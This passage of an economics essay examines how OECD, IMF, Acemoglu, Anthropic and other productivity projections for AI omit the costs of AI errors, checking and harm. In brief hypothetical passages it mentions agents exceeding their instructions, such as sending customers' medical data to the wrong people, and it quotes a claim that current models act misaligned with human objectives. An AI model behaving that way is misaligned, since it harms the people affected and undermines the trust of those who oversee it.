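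The top of the range is therefore 50% higher than before. The team added a 60% adoption path in 2025, and raising the highest adoption rate from 40% to 60% would be enough to produce that increase. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues model slow, medium and fast adoption and find that AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and the United Kingdom. The gains are smaller in Italy and Japan, at 0.2 to 0.8 points, because finance and other knowledge-intensive services make up less of those economies and fewer firms use AI.

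The 2026 paper covers all OECD and G20 countries and includes trade. It measures real income per person, which can rise when imports get cheaper even if a country's own productivity doesn't. In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year, depending on the country. Fast adoption makes the gains about 50% larger on average, and slow adoption makes them about 40% smaller. The task-level gain is still 30%.

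Filippucci and colleagues also model a country that doesn't adopt AI while everyone else does. It gains a little from cheaper imports but loses export business to rivals. AI systems cause no losses in this model, so a cautious country gives up income and gets nothing in return.

### Whether the adoption rates include AI's failures

The OECD bases its adoption rates on the history of earlier technologies, not on a calculation of which uses of AI would be profitable after accounting for errors. Ten years after a user-friendly version of each technology arrived, 23% of US firms were using electricity, about 40% were using computers or the internet, and about 60% of individuals had mobile phones. The team assumes that AI will follow one of these technologies' S-shaped adoption paths, and places each country on the path according to how many of its firms use AI now. Where comparable surveys don't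 exist, the 2026 paper estimates current use from digital infrastructure, skills and capacity for innovation.

This is defensible because early computers crashed and lost people's work, firms held back until the machines improved, and the historical path reflects that hesitation. But the path also reflects the price of rewiring a factory and the years it took for every office to get a PC. Nobody can tell how much of the 23% for electricity was due to faults, let alone whether AI's faults would slow firms down by the same amount.

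Filippucci and colleagues write in the 2024 paper that the lower adoption rate might also apply if limited reliability or a lack of social acceptance kept AI out of certain occupations. On the most generous reading, the OECD's allowance for unreliable AI is the whole gap between the 40% and 23% adoption rates, which would cut the gain by a little over 40%. The researchers also note that future systems might stop inventing answers, which could bring larger gains, but they consider it too early to include this. The paper therefore treats bad output as lowering adoption or postponing further gains, but not as causing damage.

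There is some evidence that firms are selective. In 2024 about 14% of European firms used AI for something, but only about 3% used it in core functions such as producing goods and services. The US figures were 9% and 4%. The OECD projections start from use in core functions, so a firm doesn't count as an adopter just because an employee occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot. The 2026 paper also cites work by Challapally and colleagues, who found that many firms experiment with AI but few get beyond pilot projects. Selective adoption would produce roughly this pattern, but so would a shortage of skills or usable data.

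The OECD formula applies the same 30% saving at every level of adoption. If firms adopt AI selectively, however, those with the most to gain should adopt first, and later adopters should gain less because errors cost them more or their work suits AI less well. Suppose AI saves 30% on the first 23% of exposed work and 20% on the next 17%. The average saving at 40% adoption is then about 26%, and moving from the low adoption path to the high one raises the total gain by about half instead of about three-quarters. Later adopters might do better than this because they can copy what worked elsewhere, as the OECD paper also notes. But the average saving then depends on learning, so the projection depends on how fast firms learn to avoid mistakes.

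Adoption is an even weaker sign of reliability when prices are falling. The 2026 paper reports that the quality-adjusted cost of AI models fell by about 80% in two years, and that business adoption rose by about 50% between 2024 and 2025 in both the EU and the United States. If the insurer's potential saving of 35 on claims decisions is 70 in wages minus 35 for the AI, an 80% fall in the AI's price raises that saving to 63. Errors would still cost the insurer 60, but it would now let AI decide claims because it would gain 3 overall. Adoption would rise with no improvement in reliability, and a projection that credited this use with the full 63 would overstate the gain by a factor of 21.

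### Safety rules as a cost

If failures slow adoption, rules that prevent failures ought to have some value, but the projections include only the cost of those rules. Filippucci and colleagues advise governments to resolve legal uncertainty about accountability because it may hold back productive uses of AI. This advice is sensible but incomplete. Settling the law in favour of whoever deploys the AI would also resolve the uncertainty, but it would give deployers less reason to be careful.

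The IMF's 2025 study of Europe, as quoted by Cunningham, estimates that occupational requirements, AI safety rules and privacy law could together reduce Europe's productivity gains by over 30% if they halved exposure in the tasks, occupations and sectors they affect. The projected gain of about 1% over five years would fall to less than 0.7%. The halving is an assumption, chosen as a middle ground. More importantly, the calculation leaves out any harm the rules prevent, so the result would be the same whether safety rules prevented a billion euros of damage a year or none.

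### The IMF's protected jobs

The IMF's best-known work on AI, a 2024 staff note on generative AI and the future of work, found that AI will affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and between 26% and 40% in emerging markets and low-income countries, according to the summary in The Good Men Project's *The IMF's AI and Jobs Report*. AI can affect a job by replacing the worker or by helping them. The note separates the two with an index of complementarity, which measures how likely AI is to assist the people in an occupation rather than replace them. Melina (2024) labels this "shielding" in slides on the note.

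Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, built the index. They started from an existing score of how far AI's abilities overlap with those an occupation needs, and reduced it for occupations where they thought people would stay in charge:

$$\text{adjusted exposure} = \text{exposure} \times \left(1 - (\theta - \theta_{\min})\right)$$

Here θ is complementarity, and θ-min is its lowest value in any occupation. To calculate θ, Pizzinelli and colleagues chose 11 of O*NET's 57 descriptions of working conditions, added the amount of training a job requires, and sorted the 12 items into six groups: communication, responsibility, physical conditions, criticality, routine and skills. They averaged the items within each group, then averaged the groups. θ ranges from 0.31 for hand cutters and trimmers to 0.78 for oral and maxillofacial surgeons, with a median of 0.58.

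Telemarketers and lawyers, for example, have similar exposure, but lawyers score much higher on complementarity. The index therefore treats AI as likely to assist lawyers and replace telemarketers.

"Consequence of errors" is one of three items under criticality, along with how freely and how often a worker makes decisions, so it counts for one-eighteenth of θ. Suppose two occupations differ only in this item, with scores of 30 and 90 out of 100. If θ is 0.55 for the first, it is about 0.58 for the second, and the adjustment leaves 76% of the first occupation's original exposure and 73% of the second's. The difference is small, but the two items under responsibility, for outcomes and for other people's health and safety, also raise θ, and the three items together make up more than a fifth of the index.

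The worse the consequences of a mistake, the higher an occupation's complementarity and the lower its adjusted exposure. Pizzinelli and colleagues reason that society is unlikely to hand over work such as flying aircraft or diagnosing disease completely, which seems right as a prediction about employment. But they also describe occupations with high exposure and high complementarity as best placed to benefit from AI. The danger of an error therefore helps to put a job in the group expected to gain, while the harm the error would do isn't counted anywhere.

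Suppose a pharmacist's time costs $5 per prescription and AI saves 30% of it, or $1.50. Suppose also that in one of every 20,000 prescriptions, the AI causes an extra dosing error that the pharmacist misses, which costs $40,000 in treatment and compensation. These errors cost an average of $2 per prescription, so using AI loses 50 cents on each one. If the AI instead prevented one such error in every 20,000 prescriptions, the gain would be $3.50 per prescription. This is quite possible, and Pizzinelli and colleagues expect AI to reduce human error in some critical jobs. The pharmacist's complementarity score is the same in both cases because it reflects how shielded the job is, not what happens to patients.

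Pizzinelli and colleagues set out to compare the risk of displacement between occupations, so it would be unfair to call this a mistake. They say that their analysis is a snapshot and that giving absolute numbers would not be prudent. But it would be wrong to treat a high score as evidence that someone has already accounted for dangerous errors. To account for them, an economist would have to subtract the pay of the person who stays in charge and the cost of the errors that person misses.

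The protection may not last, either. Pizzinelli and colleagues expect it to weaken as AI becomes more accurate and people come to trust it, and they add a weight, *w*, to represent this:

$$\text{adjusted exposure} = \text{exposure} \times \left(1 - w\,(\theta - \theta_{\min})\right)$$

When the weight *w* is 1, the median occupation keeps 73% of its original exposure. It keeps about 87% when *w* is 0.5, and all of it when *w* is 0, because no protection remains. The weight could also stay high or rise if AI proved unreliable or provoked a backlash.

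Survey evidence suggests that much of the public's resistance to automation depends on how well AI performs. Harvard D3, a Harvard University institute, describes research in which support for automation rose from 30% to 58% of occupations when the researchers described AI as clearly outperforming people. Better performance wasn't enough for the other 42%. But where support did change, the job had been protected by a belief about how good the AI is. The respondents were told that AI was better, whereas people outside a survey have to judge for themselves, and a system that is right 999 times in 1,000 is very persuasive until it fails.

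The index also leaves out the systems for which human control matters most. The exposure score covers what its creators call narrow AI, including language models, and excludes software that can think and act autonomously. This exclusion was reasonable when Felten and colleagues devised the score in 2021, but companies now use agents to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

### Downside scenarios

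Economists publish scenarios in which AI goes badly. The forecasting firm Oxford Economics has one called AI Disappointment. *Modelling AI's macroeconomic impact* (Santaniello and Moroz, 2026) presents it alongside a baseline and two other scenarios.

| Scenario | Adoption | Productivity | World GDP growth in the 2030s, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Breakthrough | faster than baseline | gains arrive sooner | close to 3 |
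| AI Disruption | fast | similar gains, with lasting unemployment | 2.8 |
| Baseline | 80% of possible uses by 2040 in most advanced economies | US 3.5% more productive after ten years | 2.4 |
| AI Disappointment | slower, and lower in the end | gains fall short | about 2.2 |

In the AI Disappointment scenario, firms that invested heavily in AI earn poor returns and cut their spending. Share prices come under pressure, and households feel poorer and buy less. Unreliable output might be one reason for the weak gains, but Santaniello and Moroz's scenario doesn't depend on it, because all of this could also happen with systems that behave perfectly but aren't very useful.

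None of the four scenarios combines fast adoption with losses caused by the AI itself. Such a scenario would probably look like AI Breakthrough for the first few years, because firms would be installing the same systems and reporting the same savings. An economist who accepts the adoption argument would expect firms to stop using AI that lost them money, and so has no reason to include such a scenario.

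OECD economists have written about a wider set of dangers. *Should AI stay or should AI go?*, a World Commerce Review column by some of them, mentions privacy, misinformation and bias, and in the longer term mass unemployment or even existential risks. In the 2026 paper, Filippucci and colleagues name manipulative algorithms, addictive content and AI-enabled cyberattacks as downside risks that their framework doesn't capture. Those are harms from people misusing AI, and the list doesn't include a system doing something its user never asked for.

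### Where the filter fails

The adoption argument works for costs that the adopting firm bears and foresees. An error that annoys a customer the next day reasonably fits that description, so deducting such errors from a well-measured net saving would count them twice.

Slow adoption doesn't reflect the costs that AI failures impose on people outside the firm, and those costs sometimes make adoption more attractive. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) lists algorithmic collusion among the risks of AI. In algorithmic collusion, firms' pricing systems keep prices high without any agreement between the firms. A shop whose system did this would benefit from the higher prices and have a reason to keep using it.

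Errors that take years to appear also get through. Imagine an accountancy firm that saves $30,000 a year by having AI prepare tax returns. Each year's returns contain mistakes that the tax authority finds three years later, leading to $45,000 in penalties. For three years the project is a success, saving $90,000. The firm stops using the system when the first bill arrives in the fourth year, but it still owes $135,000 in penalties for all three years of work, so it has lost $45,000 overall.

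In the meantime, its competitors have seen three good years and bought the same product. Adoption is therefore highest just before the losses become known, which is also when an economist who took rising adoption as evidence of reliability would be most confident. A longer trial would help, but a firm that waits three years to be sure may lose its clients to firms that didn't wait.

The remaining gap concerns failures that many firms share because they use the same model. When our insurer estimated what errors in claims decisions would cost, it presumably assumed that it could hire temporary claims handlers if the system broke down. Every other insurer could assume the same, and each would be right if only its own system failed. If a faulty update affected all of them in the same week, there wouldn't be enough claims handlers for everyone, and the failure would cost each insurer far more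 than it had estimated when it decided to adopt.

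## Acemoglu: tasks that are hard to judge and uses that do harm

Economists at the OECD and the IMF largely relied on firms and the public to keep bad AI out of use. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) accounts for more of AI's problems in the estimate itself. He assumes a much smaller saving on tasks where good work is hard to tell from bad, and tries to put a figure on uses of AI that make money by harming people. The other well-known projections do neither.

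### From a fifth of tasks to 0.66%

Acemoglu applies Hulten's theorem to tasks and needs four numbers:

$$\text{TFP gain} = \text{exposure} \times \text{profitable share} \times \text{labour saving} \times \text{labour share}$$

$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.535 \approx 0.0066$$

The first two give the share of GDP that AI affects within ten years, which is 4.6%. The other two give the cost saving in that share. AI cuts labour costs by 27%, and labour makes up 53.5% of costs where tasks are exposed, so total costs fall by 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

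Acemoglu's exposure figure comes from a second index by Eloundou and colleagues, produced with help from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, rather than from the measure of time savings that the OECD chose. As Arnon (2025) explains in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, the Penn Wharton estimate, this index rates how much of each task AI could complete "at high quality". The exposure figure therefore already assumes a good deal of reliability. If GPT-4 overrated what AI can do well, no later step in the formula corrects the error.

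The profitable share comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images) by Svanberg and colleagues, who found that AI would cost more than it saved on the other 77% of exposed tasks. Acemoglu considers a higher share because generative AI may differ from computer vision and costs may fall quickly. A share of 30% would raise the TFP gain to about 0.9%, but he considers the fall in costs it assumes "quite aggressive", because cheaper chips don't make programming or data cheaper. Adding a third experiment, on coding, would raise the labour saving and also give a TFP gain of about 0.9%. He leaves it out because the coding task was unusually simple, so its large saving is less likely to apply to other work.

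Acemoglu presents 0.66% as an upper limit, which is a good defence for leaving out failures, because subtracting the cost of mistakes could only lower the figure. He leaves out the cost of reorganising firms around AI for the same reason, although earlier research on digital technologies suggests that this cost could hold back productivity gains for twenty years.

But people rarely quote the figure as a ceiling. In Goldman Sachs' *Gen AI* (2024), a report for investors that includes an interview with Acemoglu, the editor writes that he "forecasts" a productivity gain of only 0.5%. A ceiling also doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether AI could make the economy less productive.

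### Faster work counted as cheaper work

The 27% is the average of a 40% saving in a writing experiment and a 14% gain in a customer service study. Both figures measure speed, and Acemoglu treats them as cost savings. This slightly overstates the second saving, because handling 14% more enquiries an hour means spending about 12% less time on each. Correcting it would lower the average only to 26%.

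Leaving out quality matters more. In the writing experiment, quality rose by 18% along with speed, according to Arnon's summary. The 27% doesn't include that improvement, so Acemoglu's estimate is lower than it might have been. But the formula would also leave out a fall in quality. Many managers would struggle to notice a 5% change in quality, yet it would have a large effect on the gain. If AI made the affected work 5% less valuable, the true saving would drop from 14.4% to about 10%, and the TFP gain from 0.66% to about 0.46%. A 5% improvement would raise the TFP gain to about 0.85%.

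### Easy and hard tasks

Acemoglu suspects that 27% is too high for much of the work AI will do, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He calls a task easy if it has a reliable measure of success and a simple link between action and result. Issuing a new password to an authorised person is easy in this sense, while diagnosing an illness is hard because the right answer depends on a lot of context and the doctor may never find out whether the diagnosis was correct. On hard tasks, AI has to learn mostly from what people did in similar cases rather than from what worked.

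Acemoglu's research assistant began sorting the 4,089 exposed tasks into easy and hard by classifying the verbs in their descriptions. He classified "compute", "transcribe" and "draft" as easy, and "advise", "diagnose" and "hire" as hard. He also classified 332 broader work activities and a random sample of 500 tasks, and a statistical model then estimated how likely each remaining task was to be easy. Weighted by pay, about 73% of the exposed work was easy.

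| Tasks | Share of GDP affected | Labour saving | Total cost saving | Contribution to TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.3% | 27% | 14.4% | 0.48% |
| Hard | 1.3% | 7% | 3.7% | 0.05% |
| All | 4.6% | | | 0.53% |

Acemoglu acknowledges that the 7% is a guess. Firms had automated few hard tasks when he wrote, so he had nothing to measure and used half of the customer service figure instead.

If nobody reliably observes results, AI can't learn from them, and the firm can't use them to catch AI's mistakes either. Acemoglu doesn't follow up this second consequence. In hiring, one of his hard tasks, suppose a company spends $1,000 of staff time on each hire and AI saves 7% of it, or $70. If AI also leads to one extra bad hire in every 200, and a bad hire costs $20,000, the company loses an average of $100 per hire, more than it saves. The company can see the saving in its staff hours but will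 probably never see the loss, because it can't know how the rejected candidates would have done. The argument that firms drop uses that lose money is therefore weakest for these tasks, yet the saving in the formula stays positive.

This makes little difference to Acemoglu's total, mainly because AI does so few hard tasks in his estimate. A net loss of 3% of labour costs on every hard task, as in the hiring example, would lower the TFP gain from 0.53% to about 0.46%. To wipe out the gain, the net loss would have to reach about 70% of labour costs on the hard tasks where AI is used, which isn't plausible for ordinary mistakes.

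Hidden errors also occur in tasks classified as easy, which include explaining regulations and most kinds of writing. A builder who gets a fluent but wrong explanation of a fire-safety rule may not discover the error until an inspection, if at all. Acemoglu concedes that his method probably understates the difficulty of some writing tasks, such as reporting the findings of climate studies, but these tasks still get the full 27%.

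The hard tasks also include evaluating the accuracy of data and maintaining safety or security. Goldman Sachs had counted similar checking as work that AI could take over. If Acemoglu is right that AI will be poor at it, people will have to do most of the checking. Some of the time they spend should then be subtracted from the savings on easy tasks, but his formula has no term for this.

### New bad tasks

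Acemoglu also considers tasks that exist only because of AI. Some of these will be useful, but others are what he calls bad tasks, such as making deepfakes, misleading advertisements, addictive social media or malicious software. People pay for these things, so they add to GDP, but they leave society worse off. In symbols,

$$W = C - E$$

where *W* is welfare, *C* is consumption and *E* is the harm done by bad tasks. GDP captures the consumption and misses the harm.

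To gauge the size of *E*, Acemoglu used an experiment in which Bursztyn and colleagues asked college students what social media was worth to them. Users would pay $59 a month to stay on TikTok and $47 to stay on Instagram while everyone else was there, an average of $53. But they would also pay $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram, an average of $19, to get everyone they knew off the platforms, themselves included. Each student stays because the others do, and most would be happier if nobody were there.

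If a platform charged each user the full $53 a month, consumption would rise by that amount, but users and the company together would be $19 worse off than if the platform didn't exist. The harm must then be $72, and each dollar of revenue comes with a net loss of 19/53, or about 36 cents.

Acemoglu then needs to know how big such activities might become. He adds up the revenues of Meta, Alphabet, Snapchat, TikTok and Twitter, which come to $460 billion or 1.64% of US GDP, and spending on IT security, at 0.28%. He assumes that attackers spend at least a third as much as defenders. The total is about 2% of GDP, and the loss is

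$$0.02 \times 0.36 = 0.0072 = 0.72\%$$

AI could thus seem to raise GDP by 2% while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72% of consumption. (The paper prints 0.072% at one point, but its introduction has the correct figure.) This loss is larger than the whole TFP gain of 0.53%. Acemoglu doesn't subtract one from the other, but doing so would imply that AI does slightly more harm than good.

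The 0.72% estimate is too uncertain to rely on heavily. Acemoglu calls it "merely suggestive", and each step in the calculation is questionable. He compares the worldwide revenues of Alphabet and Meta with the GDP of the United States alone. Alphabet accounts for two-thirds of the $460 billion, much of it from Google search, and he accepts that search advertising may not be very manipulative. Without Alphabet, the loss would be about 0.33%. The calculation also assumes that AI will create new bad activities as large as all of today's social media, search and security spending combined. The mechanism is more convincing than the estimate, because people do pay for things they would prefer nobody had.

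Security spending is a simpler case. Statisticians record a final purchase when a household buys antivirus software or a government hires people to protect its networks, and they record investment when a firm installs security software. If attackers get better tools and everyone has to spend twice as much on defence, GDP can rise even though nobody is safer. Acemoglu made the same point to Goldman Sachs, saying that a trillion dollars of investment in deepfakes would add a trillion dollars to GDP. However, fees that firms pay to security consultants don't count as final output, so his 0.28% figure is probably too high as an addition to GDP.

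### Harm from systems that obey

All of Acemoglu's bad tasks involve AI that does what its operator wants, such as an advertising system that keeps a teenager scrolling or malicious software that breaks into a hospital's records. Both would do more harm if they were more reliable and followed instructions more closely. Acemoglu therefore still assumes that AI follows instructions, even though he drops the assumption that it benefits everyone it affects.

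The formula could include failures of adherence. If a firm's agent sends customers' medical details to the wrong people, the harm to those customers belongs in *E* as much as the harm from a deepfake does. But this harm is hard to measure, because Acemoglu estimates harm as a fraction of the revenue that a bad task brings in, and an agent's mistake brings in none. An economist would need data on how often agents exceed their instructions and what it costs when they do.

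Acemoglu said more about failure in the Goldman Sachs interview than in the paper. He warned that firms which automate too much too soon may lose the flexibility and troubleshooting ability that their staff provide. This affects correctability, since a firm that has let its bookkeepers go has fewer people to find and fix the bookkeeping system's errors. He also said that he didn't see "superintelligence and evil AI" as major threats. The loss of flexibility and troubleshooting ability would lower his estimate if he could quantify it, and his view of superintelligence and evil AI helps explain why he didn't look for losses from AI acting against its users' wishes.

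By autumn 2026 his emphasis had shifted. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) quotes a September article in which Acemoglu calls it obvious that current models are "doing things that are misaligned with human objectives" and suggests that AI companies may be building "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence. He is describing a problem of adherence, and his estimate has no term for it.

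### Critics who want to add gains

The Goldman Sachs report also contains a reply by Joseph Briggs, who co-wrote the bank's 2023 estimate. Briggs puts the TFP gain at 9.2%, against Acemoglu's 0.53%, and traces more than 80% of the gap to two disagreements. The first is over how many tasks AI will automate. Acemoglu expects 4.6% within ten years, while Goldman assumes 25% once adoption is complete. The second is over which gains to count. Acemoglu counts only the savings on existing tasks, while Goldman adds the output of displaced workers in new jobs and the value of new tasks.

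History supports Briggs on new tasks. Research by David Autor, Acemoglu's MIT colleague, and others found that about 60% of US workers are in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. Acemoglu answers that this record is "not a law of nature", because it depends on which technologies people choose to develop. He says he and Goldman disagree mostly about timing, and Briggs partly agrees, since he accepts that automating many exposed tasks may not pay within ten years.

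Acemoglu doubts that doubling data and computing power will make AI twice as capable. He says open-ended work such as customer service has no clear metric for showing that output is twice as good. The lack of a clear metric also casts doubt on claims that AI rarely makes mistakes in such work.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who writes for the blog Marginal Revolution, objects to the method as a whole. A new good had no price before it existed, so it can be worth far more than a small saving on an old one. Acemoglu's core model has only one good, so it leaves out the value of new ones. Cowen adds that AI may raise productivity by driving the least efficient firms out of business, as international trade does, and the model omits this too.

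Acemoglu excludes new tasks because they are hard to measure, they may need new institutions and policies, and the technology industry is putting its effort into automation and online advertising instead. Cowen thinks the claim about the industry is wrong, and points out that Acemoglu never says the gains from new tasks will be small. This is a fair criticism of the headline figure, which is a ceiling only on the savings from existing tasks. AI's total effect could be larger if new tasks bring large gains.

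The comparison with social media has drawn the most doubt. Cowen asks whether anyone uses an image generator only because their friends do, while wishing it didn't exist. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly objects that Acemoglu offers no evidence that AI's harms will resemble those of social media, or that bad new tasks will outweigh good ones. Both objections seem right about chatbots and image generators, which people mostly use alone, but they are weaker for deepfakes and cyberattacks, whose victims never chose to take part.

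Acemoglu treats security unevenly. He mentions that AI could do existing IT security work better, but he leaves out this kind of gain because he expects generative AI to affect other tasks. He then counts the extra spending on attack and defence among the harms, so his method misses the benefit if AI helps defenders more than attackers.

These critics would all raise the estimate, and none of them proposes a deduction for work that AI gets wrong. That deduction matters more as AI does more work. If mistakes reduce the value of every task that AI performs by 1%, the loss is about 0.05% of GDP with Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks and 0.25% with Goldman's 25%.

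### The same formula with larger inputs

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) used Acemoglu's formula but interpreted the evidence differently. Arnon also used the formula and added a timetable for adoption.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Arnon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | 23% |
| Labour saving | 27% | 40% | 25%, rising to 40% |
| TFP gain after about ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 1.5% |

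Aghion and Bunel's estimated gain is 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's. They assume exposure three times as high as his, a profitable share a little over twice as high, and a saving about one and a half times as high. Their range runs from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, using the lowest and highest plausible values for each input.

The 60% is a share of jobs, taken from IMF work by Pizzinelli and colleagues, but Aghion and Bunel treat it as a share of tasks. An exposed job still contains tasks that AI can't do, so 60% is probably too high. They also drop the IMF's adjustment for jobs in which people are likely to stay in charge because mistakes are dangerous, so a surgeon's exposure, for example, counts in full.

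Their profitable share rises to 50% because they expect computing costs to fall by 22% a year. AI therefore spreads to more tasks as it gets cheaper, whether or not it makes fewer mistakes, and some of those tasks will be hard. If 27% of the affected work were hard, as in Acemoglu's classification, hard tasks would account for about 8% of GDP instead of 1.3%. Applying his 7% saving to those tasks would cut the total gain from 6.8% to 5.3%, and a loss of 10% of labour costs on them would cut it to about 4.5%. An error rate that hardly affects Acemoglu's estimate would therefore noticeably lower theirs.

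Aghion and Bunel discuss what might make their estimate too high, but they concentrate on weak competition among the companies that control data and computing power. They present errors as something AI prevents, citing a French survey in which 51% of employers using AI said that it reduced the risk of error. They come closest to discussing verification cost when they note that researchers still have to test the new materials that AI proposes. That remark concerns the production of ideas, which their estimate excludes.

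Their second estimate assumes that AI will raise productivity growth by an amount similar to earlier technologies. Productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points a year when European industry adopted electricity and by 0.8 points during the American computer boom. This method accounts for failures better than the formula does, because growth in the 1920s already reflected the output that factories lost to electrical fires and breakdowns. It works for AI only if AI's failures are about as harmful, relative to its benefits, as those of electricity or computers.

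US data can't yet show which inputs are right. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far and that most firms use AI little or not at all. Acemoglu's figure of about 0.07 points a year would be nearly impossible to see in national statistics, and Arnon puts the effect in 2025 at only 0.01 points. Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points should eventually be visible.

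Arnon's estimate of exposure is twice Acemoglu's, although both use the same ratings, which sort tasks into five groups by how much of the work AI could do. Acemoglu counts only tasks where AI could do at least 90% of the work. Arnon also counts tasks where it could do 50% to 90%, and argues that Acemoglu left them out by misreading the scale. Arnon seems to be correct, going by the scale's definitions. But in this middle group, a person has to do the remaining 10% to 50% of the work and combine it with AI's part. The formula gives these tasks the same percentage saving as the others, weighted by the part AI can do, and doesn't deduct the time spent combining the two parts.

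The 25% saving is an average across seven studies that measured different things. Some measured speed or the number of tasks completed, but one found that job applicants who had algorithmic help writing their résumés were 8% more likely to be hired, and another found that AI interviews led to 17% more people starting jobs. The last two results may well be benefits, but they aren't reductions in the cost of a task.

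Arnon is more explicit than the others about what the projection leaves out. Arnon first lists changes in product quality, "including potential decreases", and adds that AI's effect on innovation could be negative. The 1.5% therefore assumes unchanged quality, and Arnon does not say how much a decline would change it. The Penn Wharton researchers are now using their work on AI to project the federal budget, and in a very preliminary analysis, AI reduces deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035.

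## Counting failed tasks, checking and repair as separate costs

Acemoglu had to guess how much less AI would save on hard tasks, and Arnon mentioned that quality might be lower but did not quantify it. An economist who measures how often AI fails can include the cost of failure as a separate term.

Separating these costs helps because speed and reliability don't have to improve together. Suppose a new model reviews a contract in one minute instead of two but gets just as many reviews wrong. An economist who uses a single figure for the cost saving would raise it, and readers couldn't tell whether it allowed for the errors. With separate figures for the attempt, the checking and the repair, a critic can say which one is wrong, and a firm can measure it. Economists at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, did part of this when they adjusted their own growth estimate for failed tasks.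 The adjustment removed between a third and almost half of the projected gain.

### Where the 1.8 points came from

In November 2025 Anthropic estimated that existing AI models could raise annual US labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points over the next decade, roughly doubling the recent rate. Its researchers sampled 100,000 conversations from the company's chat service and used Claude to estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took the user with AI. The average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%. Savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to 95% for compiling information from reports.

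The researchers matched the conversations to O*NET tasks and took the logarithm of the ratio between the two times. Following Hulten's theorem, they weighted each result by the task's share of US wages and added up the results. Tasks that didn't appear in the sample counted as zero. The total is about 18% over ten years. An 80% cut in time gives a logarithm of 1.61, so if every saving were that large, tasks making up only about 11% of wages would produce that total.

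Anthropic assumed that within ten years the whole US economy would use AI for these tasks, which is optimistic, and that the models would get no better, which is pessimistic. It presented the result as an exercise, not a prediction.

The time estimates are rough. Anthropic tested them on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the actual time. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. Claude came close to the developers even though it was given only a title and a short description of each task, but the developers' forecasts weren't very accurate either. Claude also overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. Anthropic had no similar records for lesson plans or legal work.

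The estimate also excluded any time spent after the conversation ended. If a user got a draft in 11 minutes and spent the evening correcting it, the task counted as 11 minutes. Anthropic stated this limitation prominently and noted that controlled experiments had usually found smaller time savings, between 14% and 56%, and that one had found a loss of time.

### Multiplying by the success rate

Two months later, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) revisited the estimate in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* because it ignored reliability. They used a million chat conversations and a million records from Anthropic's application programming interface (API), which firms use to build Claude into their own software, and had Claude judge whether it had completed each task. Claude judged that it had succeeded in 67% of the chats and 49% of the API records.

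For each task, they multiplied the gain by the success rate:

$$\text{adjusted gain} = p \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{time without AI}}{\text{time with AI}}\right)$$

A task that AI makes five times faster has a gain of 1.61, and a success rate *p* of 67% lowers that to 1.08. The economy-wide estimate fell from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 with the chat data and 1.0 with the API data. Even 1.0 would be enough to bring US productivity growth back to the rates of the late 1990s.

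Appel and colleagues also allowed for bottlenecks. A teacher who plans lessons faster still spends the same hours in the classroom. The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. An elasticity of 1 gives the standard calculation, while at 0.5 slow tasks hold back the whole job. If a job is split equally between a task that AI makes five times faster and one that it doesn't affect, the worker becomes 2.2 times as productive with an elasticity of 1, but only 1.7 times as productive with an elasticity of 0.5.

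| Extra US labour productivity growth, points a year | Chat data | API data |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Success rates | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Bottlenecks (elasticity of 0.5) | about 0.9 | about 0.7 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Success rates make little difference once there are bottlenecks, because the slow tasks limit the job however well the fast ones go. This would change if checking AI output were the slow task, but Appel and colleagues had no data on checking.

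Appel and colleagues counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations, a threshold they chose because it reproduced the earlier figure of 1.8. Without it, the unadjusted figure would be about 5 points a year, so the threshold affects the result more than either adjustment does. The proportion by which failures reduce the estimate is therefore more informative than the adjusted figures of 1.2 and 1.0.

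### Longer tasks fail more often

In the API data, the success rate falls from around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more, crossing 50% at 3.5 hours. In chats it falls more slowly and would reach 50% at about 19 hours if the trend continued in a straight line.

Appel and colleagues suggest that chat users do better on long tasks because they break the tasks into steps and correct Claude along the way. If so, part of the higher success rate comes from human work. Chat users spent an average of 15 minutes on a task, compared with 5 minutes in the API data, although the chat tasks were also longer.

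People also choose which tasks to give to AI, and they presumably avoid those they expect it to fail. The growth estimate assumes that everyone will eventually use AI for every instance of these tasks, but the success rates come from instances that users picked. Firms that extended AI to the remaining instances would probably see more failures, at least with the same models. Better models might not raise the measured success rate much, because users would bring them harder work.

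### Using Claude to grade Claude

The success rates depend on how accurately Claude judges its own work. Appel and colleagues compared its judgement with human ratings on a small set of chats whose users had sent feedback. For the API, they used internal and artificial examples. They describe the measure as "directionally accurate", so tasks with higher ratings probably succeed more often. That is enough to rank tasks, but the growth estimate depends on the actual success rates. If the true rate in chats were 57% instead of 67%, the estimate would fall from 1.2 to about 1.0.

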